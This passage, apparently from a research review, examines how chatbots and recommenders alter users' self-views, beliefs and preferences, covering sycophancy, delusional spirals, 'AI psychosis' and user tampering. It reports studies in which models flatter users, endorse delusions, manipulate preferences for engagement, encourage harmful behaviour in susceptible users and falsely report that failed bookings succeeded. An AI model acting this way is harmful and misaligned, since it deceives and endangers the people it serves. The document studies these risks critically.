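The change after personal conversations is small, equivalent to about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale for each of 20 traits. People who discussed impersonal topics also moved toward GPT-4o, almost half as far, and their change was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that people moved toward GPT-4o only when they discussed personal topics. The difference between the two groups was significant, though, so discussing personal topics does seem to increase the change.

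Participants who had longer conversations moved further toward GPT-4o, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25), with length accounting for about 6% of the variation. Participants could stop any time after the first five minutes, so those who felt more at ease with the chatbot may have both talked longer and changed more. The correlation therefore doesn't show that talking longer caused more change.

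The participants who discussed personal topics also became more like one another. The average distance between any two of them fell by about 5%, from 5.32 to 5.07. The researchers' statistical test counted the 1,035 possible pairs as separate observations, though the pairs come from only 46 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues worry that a popular assistant could make millions of people's self-conceptions more alike. That would require the change to last and build up over many conversations, which their experiment didn't test.

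Only about a dozen of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, so GPT-4o hardly ever told people outright what they were like. Of the 46 participants who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had not noticed any change.

### Other explanations for the change

The experiment's biggest weakness is that GPT-4o rated itself very flatteringly, between 65% and 87% on every pleasant trait and below 18% on every unpleasant one. Anyone who began to see themselves more favorably would therefore usually move toward GPT-4o's ratings, whether or not its personality had influenced them. Participants' average self-ratings fell on all eight unpleasant traits, by 3.8 points on average, and rose by an average of 1.1 points across the pleasant ones. Much of the movement toward GPT-4o therefore came from people describing themselves as less cranky, hot-tempered and stingy.

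Participants started out with higher average ratings than GPT-4o on four pleasant traits, which can help separate the two explanations. Those ratings should have fallen if people were copying GPT-4o, but risen if they were just seeing themselves more favourably.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
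| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two ratings rose and two fell, none by more than two points, so these traits don't settle the question. The pleasant traits that rose most, "enthusiastic" and "outgoing", give some support for copying, because they were among those on which GPT-4o scored furthest above the participants. But participants had also rated themselves fairly low on these traits, so their ratings had more room to rise.

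Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, are a less convincing explanation for copying, because few people would guess that the researchers expected them to become more like a chatbot. Participants may still have wanted to seem pleasant, especially when they saw the same questions for the second time in half an hour. Li and colleagues argue that repeating the questionnaire can't explain the result, because the groups changed by different amounts. That difference shows that repetition isn't the whole explanation, but repetition could account for the change both groups shared.

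The topics could account for the rest. The personal topics included an accomplishment people were proud of, what they were grateful for and what they valued in a friendship, while the impersonal ones included gardening tips and flying cars. Thinking about the personal topics can bring a person's better qualities to mind for a few minutes, and writing about them in a diary might do the same. To isolate the chatbot's influence, researchers would need another group that writes about the personal topics without getting replies.

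An even better test would give the chatbot a different personality. If people who talked to a reserved, blunt chatbot came to describe themselves as more reserved and blunt, a general improvement in self-image could not explain it. Researchers would also have to ask people to describe themselves again days later, to see whether the change lasted. Li and colleagues describe the change they found as short-term, though they cite research in which changes from human conversations persisted. Their experiment is good evidence that people describe themselves slightly differently straight after a personal conversation with an assistant, but weak evidence that they take on its traits.

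### Flattery and the user's own conduct

Li and colleagues also found that participants who moved further toward GPT-4o enjoyed the conversation more. But people may not generally prefer assistants with personalities like theirs. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an assistant that took a randomly chosen side and acted either introverted or extroverted. People rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality made little or no difference, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent. Companies that train assistants on users' approval therefore have more to gain from assistants that agree with users than from ones that match their personalities.

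Assistants can also endorse what users have done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When human readers had not sided with the poster, the models still endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in total. In the live study, people discussed a real past conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant over eight rounds. The sycophantic one left people more convinced they had been right. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the other results: affirmation encouraged people to shift responsibility and justify themselves, and made them less willing to repair the relationship, but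 also raised their trust in the AI. Because the live study compared only these two kinds of assistant, part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic one making people doubt themselves.

An assistant that tells users they were right in an argument is judging their conduct, not describing their character. Users can accept that judgment without changing how they see themselves. But if they hear it after every argument, they might conclude that they are reasonable and the people around them are difficult. A study of one conversation can't show whether this happens.

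Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites, comes closer to measuring how people see themselves. In its experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits. A few minutes of chat can't make a whole group more intelligent or kinder, so the rise in the group's self-ratings relative to other participants suggests that flattery distorted those ratings, even if some people in the group really are better than average.

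### How agreement creates confidence

An assistant can flatter and mislead people without praising them, by choosing true examples that fit what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out what this would do to a perfectly rational person. Normally people learn from data that the world produces, whether or not the data fit their hypothesis. A sycophantic assistant instead selects data that would be likely if the hypothesis were true. Someone who doesn't realise this will become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

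Suppose the student thinks there is a 20% chance they have ADHD, and the assistant mentions three common experiences they recognise. The student assumes that each is twice as likely in someone with ADHD as in someone without it. Their odds start at 1 to 4 and double three times to reach 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the assistant chose the examples only because they matched what the student had already described, the student has learned nothing and the probability should still be 20%.

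The paper also tested this idea on people, who had to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence as much as one explicitly told to confirm people's guesses. People did better when they saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, because some of these contradicted their guesses. The task did not involve beliefs about oneself, which could be harder to shift because people have years of other evidence. But a person who wonders whether they are unusually sensitive may never get a clear correction, because that question lacks the definite answer that a number rule has.

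### Whether users notice flattery

Many users notice flattery, and some dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and found that many users considered it irritating rather than harmful. Only about 0.26% worried that it inflates people's self-importance or distorts how they see themselves. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction to the chatbot's validation.

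Distorted self-conceptions could still be common. People who have come to think too highly of themselves have difficulty noticing it, and those who complain about flattery are probably the ones it affects least. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes the plausible prediction that repeated praise leads to unrealistic self-assessment over time, but it supports this with argument rather than measurements.

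### Users who say they understand themselves better

Some users say talking to an assistant has helped them understand themselves. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions or general-purpose assistants for between four months and five years. One said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words "gives me a greater sense of this is how I identify". Another, who filtered what they told their therapist but could talk to the AI for hours, called it "a more accurate mirror".

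These users mostly described affirmation and reflection, not a diagnosis. Putting a vague feeling into words can help even if the assistant contributes little, just as writing in a diary can. Being able to speak freely also helps. One autistic participant felt safer sharing certain things with AI because other people judged them for oversharing.

But feeling understood is weak evidence of being understood correctly. The participant who compared the AI to a mirror may have told it more than their therapist knew, but they told it only their side of the story. Another participant said of their companion's understanding, "It's built on what I taught it". If a user leaves out every argument they started, a patient and attentive assistant may help them form a clear but mistaken picture of themselves.

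The participants couldn't always tell what had helped. One had become more confident and more eager for company, but didn't know whether this came from working through psychological problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". Eom and Renner recruited all their participants from Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who tried one and found it useless are unlikely to spend much time. The interviews therefore show that some people find these conversations clarifying, but not how common that is or whether their new views of themselves are accurate.

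The participant who felt judged for oversharing gives the most persuasive account. They used a dedicated therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse their social interactions, then deleted it because "I realized I can do it on my own". If they were right, they had learned to analyse their interactions without the assistant, and people who know them might be able to confirm it.

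## Long exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce each other

Some people talk to an assistant every day for months, and each answer can depend on what both sides have already written. Experiments on flattery usually last minutes, so they can't show the effects of such long exchanges. In the worst cases, people have come to believe that they have supernatural powers or have overturned physics. Psychiatrists call such beliefs delusions, meaning that the person holds on to them despite strong evidence against them. Many delusions are also self-conceptions, because they concern the person's own abilities or importance.

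### How a belief could grow

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism they call bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

A user may first state a belief tentatively, such as a suspicion that colleagues are leaving them out. The chatbot bases its reply on the conversation so far, including the suspicion, and training on people's approval makes it more likely to agree. The reply sounds confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so the user takes it as independent support and states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. With more of the suspicion now in the conversation, the chatbot's next reply goes further in supporting it.

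The user may also come to think that the chatbot understands and cares about them, which could make its replies more persuasive. Users who then spend less time with other people hear less disagreement. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with mental health conditions. For example, people with psychosis, who lose touch with reality, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. But the researchers think the mechanism probably affects other users in subtler ways. The student from the earlier example could be one of them if, over a few weeks, "do I have ADHD?" becomes "my ADHD is ruining my degree" and the assistant adopts each new wording.

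To test the mechanism, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, play a user and another play the chatbot. Each conversation ran for 10 turns and began with the user saying their team had not invited them to lunch. Prompts gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from the user predicted a more paranoid reply from the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45), and a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the user (0.37).

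Some of this follows from the researchers' assumptions. They gave some of the chatbots a paranoid character from the start because a long conversation might plausibly produce one, so the simulations can't show that it would. The simulated user was also a language model, and language models tend to match the text they are continuing, so the two coefficients may measure the same tendency of GPT-4o-mini twice. The simulations are fair evidence that this model adapts to paranoid messages, but not that a person would adapt to the chatbot, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge.

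### A rational user who still goes wrong

In theory, a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other even if the user reasons well. The mathematical analysis in the previous section showed that examples chosen to fit a belief can create unjustified confidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, add feedback, so the user's growing confidence affects what the chatbot says next.

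In the model, a user starts out thinking a claim has a 50% chance of being true. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the more they believe one side, the more often they voice it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user treats every reply as impartial.

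Each reply that supports a claim multiplies the user's odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A single supportive reply therefore raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%, which makes them more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round and get more support for it. Once supportive replies outnumber opposing ones by 12, the odds are about 130 to 1 and the user is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user becomes this sure of something false.

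In simulated conversations, catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. These users tried to judge from its replies how sycophantic it was, and did so best when it flattered them most of the time, so moderate flattery was more dangerous to them. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Torres eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued.

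The user in the model learns about the claim only from the chatbot, while most people can also ask a friend or look something up. So although the model shows that spirals don't require irrational users, it can't be used to estimate how often they happen. It also suggests why isolation could be so harmful, since an isolated person is more like the user in the model.

### The chat logs of 19 users

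In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few whose cases they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

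The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a declaration of love or a claim to be conscious. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label all 391,562 messages with the codes that applied. According to these labels, chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. Messages of this second kind appeared in 18 of the 19 users' logs. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

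These percentages are probably too high. The researchers checked 280 of Gemini's classifications of randomly chosen messages. Gemini had marked a code as present in 49 cases, while a majority of the human raters did so in only 25. If Gemini overcounted grand claims to the same extent, the true figure would be about a fifth of chatbot messages, though Gemini's accuracy varied between codes. Two participants also account for almost half of the messages, so the overall percentages may describe them better than the other 17.

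The paper reports that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper). This is its most striking figure but also its most loosely defined, because it includes replies that summarise what the user has just said, which counsellors do too.

Moore and colleagues then looked at how long conversations continued after these messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and it was also longer after the chatbot made a grand claim about the user.

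The analysis mainly shows that long conversations contain more of these messages, and doesn't establish that the messages keep people talking. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and a message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has far more after it than one halfway through a conversation of 20. People who are already attached to a chatbot may also talk to it for longer. The researchers accept that cause and effect could run in either direction.

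The order of messages is a little more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This fits the first half of the mechanism, in which the chatbot adapts to the user.

Because these users volunteered after being harmed, the study can't show how common such cases are. It also has no logs from people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm. Chatbots may tell many of those people that their ideas are revolutionary too, so the study can't show that such claims are more common in harmful conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

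### Who influenced whom

These logs are consistent with the sceptical view that users brought the delusions and chatbots echoed them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this view with logs from the same project. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a message endorsing a delusion raised the odds that later messages would too, and how quickly this influence faded.

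| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did the most to keep delusions going. If that is right, starting a new conversation should help, unless the chatbot's memory carries the old one over. Some users, though, try to carry the chatbot's personality into new conversations themselves. One participant in the log study had the chatbot write a message for this purpose, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

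A statistical model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs better than one in which they did not. But Mehta and colleagues make clear that this only means a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next. If a user spends an evening discussing their theory of consciousness, both sides will produce delusional messages, regardless of which one is influencing the other. The marking may also have created some of the pattern. The language model that marked the messages was given the three previous messages each time, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to mark the user's next message as delusional. An experiment would be more convincing, but it would be unethical to try to give people delusions.

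### Compared with Hacking's loop

In a spiral between a user and a chatbot, the user changes what they believe about themselves and the chatbot changes what it writes to them. The user might become convinced, for example, that they are a prophet of a religion nobody else has heard of. Unlike Hacking's loop, this spiral doesn't need a shared category or experts to revise it. The underlying language model and other users' conversations stay the same.

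The closest parallel in Hacking's work is a single therapist and patient looking for alternate personalities, before enough others had done the same to lead psychiatrists to change the diagnosis.

Separate spirals can resemble one another. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin calls the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one" and reports recurring themes. Users who don't know of each other could arrive at the same ideas because they talk to the same model or have read the same posts online. A support group may also attract people with similar stories.

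### "AI psychosis" as a label

These experiences now share the name "AI psychosis." In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that posts about it had gone viral and that experts considered it an informal label rather than a diagnosis. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* also says it is not a formal diagnosis. Professionals have adopted the phrase anyway, and it appears in the titles of the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) gives it a working definition: chatbot use that makes psychosis worse.

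"AI psychosis" therefore has most of the elements Hacking found around multiple personality: a classification, people to whom it applies, experts, a support group, lawsuits and a popular theory of the cause. The theory, which the name suggests, is that flattery by chatbots drives people mad. But the name isn't settled. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Landymore, in *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder*, quotes a clinical psychologist who predicts "new categories of disorders that exist because of AI".

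None of this shows that users interpret their own experience through the label. Researchers could investigate this with chat logs, which record what people wrote at the time and which Hacking never had. If someone who once described a spiritual awakening now calls it an episode of AI psychosis, researchers can compare the two accounts and ask when the person first came across the phrase. They could also run a trial like the one in Toronto, asking heavy users to read about either AI psychosis or an unrelated subject and then describe an intense conversation they have had.

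To show that the label changes the experience itself, researchers would also need to find that new cases were becoming more like the press descriptions, especially among people who had read them. The loop would be complete only if clinicians then revised their idea of AI psychosis in response to those cases.

A rise in recorded cases would not be enough to show a loop, since doctors who know the term may ask more patients about chatbots. The 19 logs are not enough either, because some volunteers probably knew the idea before they described what had happened to them. The researchers recruited after the phrase had spread, and their public announcements included a Bloomberg feature on delusions among ChatGPT users. For now, people use "AI psychosis" as a category, but there is no good evidence of a loop.

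Adopting the label might still help someone in a spiral to recognise what is happening and stop. It might also lead someone with a treatable illness to blame the chatbot and not see a doctor.

### Harm that builds up

One early warning, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), blamed chatbots for many harms, including delusions, but called its evidence "necessarily anecdotal". Researchers have since tried to test chatbots systematically, usually by grading single replies or very short conversations.

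*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that such tests miss harm that accumulates over hundreds of exchanges. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a dozen true and individually harmless replies can be enough to make a user sure of something false. Morrin adds that a user can deteriorate even if no reply is unsafe, by losing sleep or withdrawing from other people. Tests should therefore follow the whole conversation and also assess the user, for example by asking how certain they are and whether they would still consider evidence against their belief. Transcripts alone are not enough, because two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind.

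Some evidence suggests that the length of a conversation affects how well a chatbot responds. Morrin describes a 40-turn test in which OpenAI found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 handled suicide and self-harm less well as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with distressed users, in matched versions with and without a delusion. When the user had a delusion, three small open-weight models confirmed it in 53% to 61% of their replies, a larger one in 41%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 5%. The failures depended on how far a model had already accepted the user's premises, not on how warmly it responded to their feelings. The results support Morrin's argument, but they also show that developers can build chatbots that mostly avoid the problem,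 at least for 16 turns, though the longest conversation in the 19 users' logs had 5,067 messages.

### Illness already under way

The opposing view is that chatbots mostly reveal an illness that would have developed anyway. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Someone who is already becoming psychotic may sleep little, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot all night, which can make the chatbot look like the cause.

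The best evidence for this view comes from Bergson and colleagues, who searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 cases of AI psychosis, or 0.013%. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. In another 6, the AI itself had become the focus of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, or heavy chatbot use may be one of its first signs.

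The 0.013% figure probably understates the problem, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. The researchers also counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so they would have missed anyone who held a delusion for a month and recovered without a diagnosis. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. The researchers say their figure agrees with this estimate, though OpenAI's is about five times as high.

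Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Torres had no history of mental illness, which seems to count against the sceptics. But he increased his ketamine use on the chatbot's advice, so he was apparently already taking a drug that can distort the sense of reality.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A chatbot that makes an existing illness worse also does harm, and this is the most common pattern in the Vanderbilt records. Hudon and Stip's *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) treats the chatbot as a source of stress that acts on people who are already vulnerable, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Even if someone would have become ill without a chatbot, the chatbot may influence whether they come to see themselves as a prophet, a persecuted genius or the only person who can free a conscious machine.

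## Systems that change what users want

A chatbot can change what someone believes, for example by convincing them they are a prophet. Recommenders and assistants may also change what people want, from their taste in videos to how much they care about a career compared with their family. These changes can also affect how people see themselves, since people have beliefs about their own values. Some researchers worry that systems will learn to change what users want because doing so may make them easier to please.

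### What counts as a changed preference

When a system's choices change what a user wants, the change is called an induced preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies how a company could predict and limit such shifts.

It is hard to tell from a viewing record whether a recommender has changed what a user wants. Suppose a student watches more and more videos about ADHD. The student may always have been curious about ADHD, and the recommender took three weeks to learn that preference. Or the student may already have wanted these videos but couldn't find them until the recommender supplied them. In both cases the student wants the same things as before.

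A changed preference is hard to distinguish from a changed belief. A student who comes to think they have ADHD may want to watch videos about it only because they want to do well in their degree and expect the videos to help. If an assessment finds they don't have ADHD, that reason disappears. If they still want to watch the videos because they have come to enjoy them, their preference has changed as well as their belief.

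Research on recommenders often blurs this distinction. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" for whatever explains a user's choices at a given moment. That definition is enough to predict what users will view, but not to tell whether their goals have changed.

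Some philosophers also doubt that people have fixed preferences for a system to disturb. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) argues that preferences arise from a person's relationships with other people, their surroundings and their tools. If so, every preference has outside influences, and showing that a feed influenced one is not enough to show that something went wrong. But some influences can still be better for people than others, as Schiller and colleagues accept.

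### Why changing users can pay

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Someone who clicks only on celebrity news is easier to predict than someone who reads a bit of everything. The recommender could narrow the broader reader's interests, or it could drive that reader away and keep the more predictable users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised a similar worry in 2019.

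A recommender can learn to change what users want without anyone intending it. If it is trained only to get the next click, it isn't rewarded for what the user does next week, so training doesn't encourage it to change users for later gain. But companies have become more interested in long-term engagement, and they often pursue it with reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries different actions and adjusts toward those that lead to more reward, including reward that comes much later. If changing a user now leads to more clicks later, the software can learn to do it.

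Krueger and colleagues showed that such an incentive can also take effect by accident. They trained software on a simple game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. Software trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, and it almost never did. But it often cooperated once the researchers added an outer process that trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had been cooperating had higher scores when the process compared them, so it kept them.

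In a simulated news recommender, the same outer process made predictions more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article at the top always increased interest in its topic. The experiment therefore can't show that real readers respond this way, but it does show that a technical change to training can make a recommender influence its users more, even if its official goal stays the same.

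### A worked example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one video a week and earns a point whenever the user watches it. The user watches neutral videos, such as cooking videos, with probability 0.6. They watch videos about a diagnosis with probability 0.4 at first, but this rises by 0.1 after each showing until it reaches 0.9. Over three weeks, showing only neutral videos earns the recommender an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, and showing only diagnosis videos earns it 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5.

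| Weeks | Neutral videos | Diagnosis videos |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

A recommender that maximises only the next view will choose the neutral video, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. One that maximises views over ten weeks will show diagnosis videos every week, because the views gained later outnumber those lost at the start.

Carroll and colleagues propose a penalty for such shifts. In a simple version, the recommender gets a second score for each video, based on how likely the user would be to watch it if their preferences had never changed. In the example, this score is always 0.6 for neutral videos and 0.4 for diagnosis videos. Over ten weeks, neutral videos now score 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0 and diagnosis videos score 7.5 + 4.0 = 11.5, so the recommender chooses neutral ones. Over twenty weeks, however, diagnosis videos total 24.5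 and neutral videos 24.0, so the recommender chooses diagnosis videos again. The second score would need about one and a half times the weight of the first for neutral videos to score higher over any period.

The example assumes that each showing increases interest. But people also get bored, and if each showing lowered the probability instead, diagnosis videos would never become the better choice. The recommender also needs data from people who have already seen many of these videos, or it can't learn that the later weeks make up for the earlier ones. Some users might also leave the platform while seeing videos they don't yet like.

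A short-sighted recommender isn't completely safe either. If it shows the diagnosis video three times just to gather data, the probability rises to 0.7, and that video becomes the best choice for the next view as well.

The penalty protects the user's first preferences, which would be bad for someone with undiagnosed ADHD who learns something useful from the videos. It also requires a choice between a person's earlier and later preferences. Krueger and colleagues did not want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

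Carroll and colleagues partly deal with this by also comparing the user's change with the change that would have happened under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call "natural". But in the example, a random feed that showed five diagnosis videos in ten weeks would also raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.9. By that standard, the recommender's effect by week ten would look natural.

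### Recommenders with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences people's opinions to increase their later engagement. Their test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations can't change anyone's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence on users.

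They tested this with a simulated recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles with a probability of 0.4 and on others with 0.1. Seeing an article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

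In the simulation, the recommender learned to first find out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, even though they rarely clicked on them. By the second half, these users had become more partisan, and the recommender showed them left-wing articles. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists did not become more partisan, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked.

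A much cruder recommender did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first third of the articles and then stuck with whichever had received the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have received a similar reward. But the similar reward also means that a company in this position would lose little by ruling out the manipulative strategy.

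The simulation by Carroll and colleagues suggests a greater harm. The simulated users drifted toward preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, and some preferences made their choices more predictable and so more profitable. The table compares total engagement for three recommenders with what it would have been if users had watched the same items with their original preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by original preferences |
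|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Considers the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Considers the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would not originally have liked. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it leaves the recommender doing worse than one that considers only the next choice. The loss was about 14% in another version, which they trained on a model of users learned from past records. Either loss would matter to most companies that sell advertising.

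As their designers acknowledge, both simulations let the recommender get better results by changing people. They show that software can find and use such an opportunity if it exists. A simulation can't establish how often it exists, because that depends on how real people respond to what they see.

### Training assistants on users' approval

Developers of assistants have a similar reason to train on ordinary users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside others that scored helpfulness and safety.

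In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than a version not trained for them. Its tone also became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began adding phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. Users' approval can therefore change how an assistant behaves. But people who send more hearts may just be returning a friendly goodbye, and haven't necessarily come to want anything different.

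Training on approval could also lead an assistant to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users and a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some, the susceptible users, approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

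Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It could recognise susceptible users because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although an assistant's memory could contain similar clues.

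Such targeting is hard to detect because most conversations look normal. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible did no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler problems. For example, when its booking tool failed, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking.

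These experiments are weaker evidence that assistants change what people want. The therapy chatbot encouraged susceptible users to do something harmful that they already wanted to do. In another setting, users were undecided about choices such as taking up smoking, and training made the assistant much better at persuading them to go ahead. But the simulated users then had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

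The training also rewarded the assistant over only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not make the assistant noticeably more harmful. The results therefore support the claim that an assistant can learn to exploit what susceptible people already approve of, but they don't test the worked example's longer-term strategy of accepting less approval now to get more later.

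### How well the targeting result holds up

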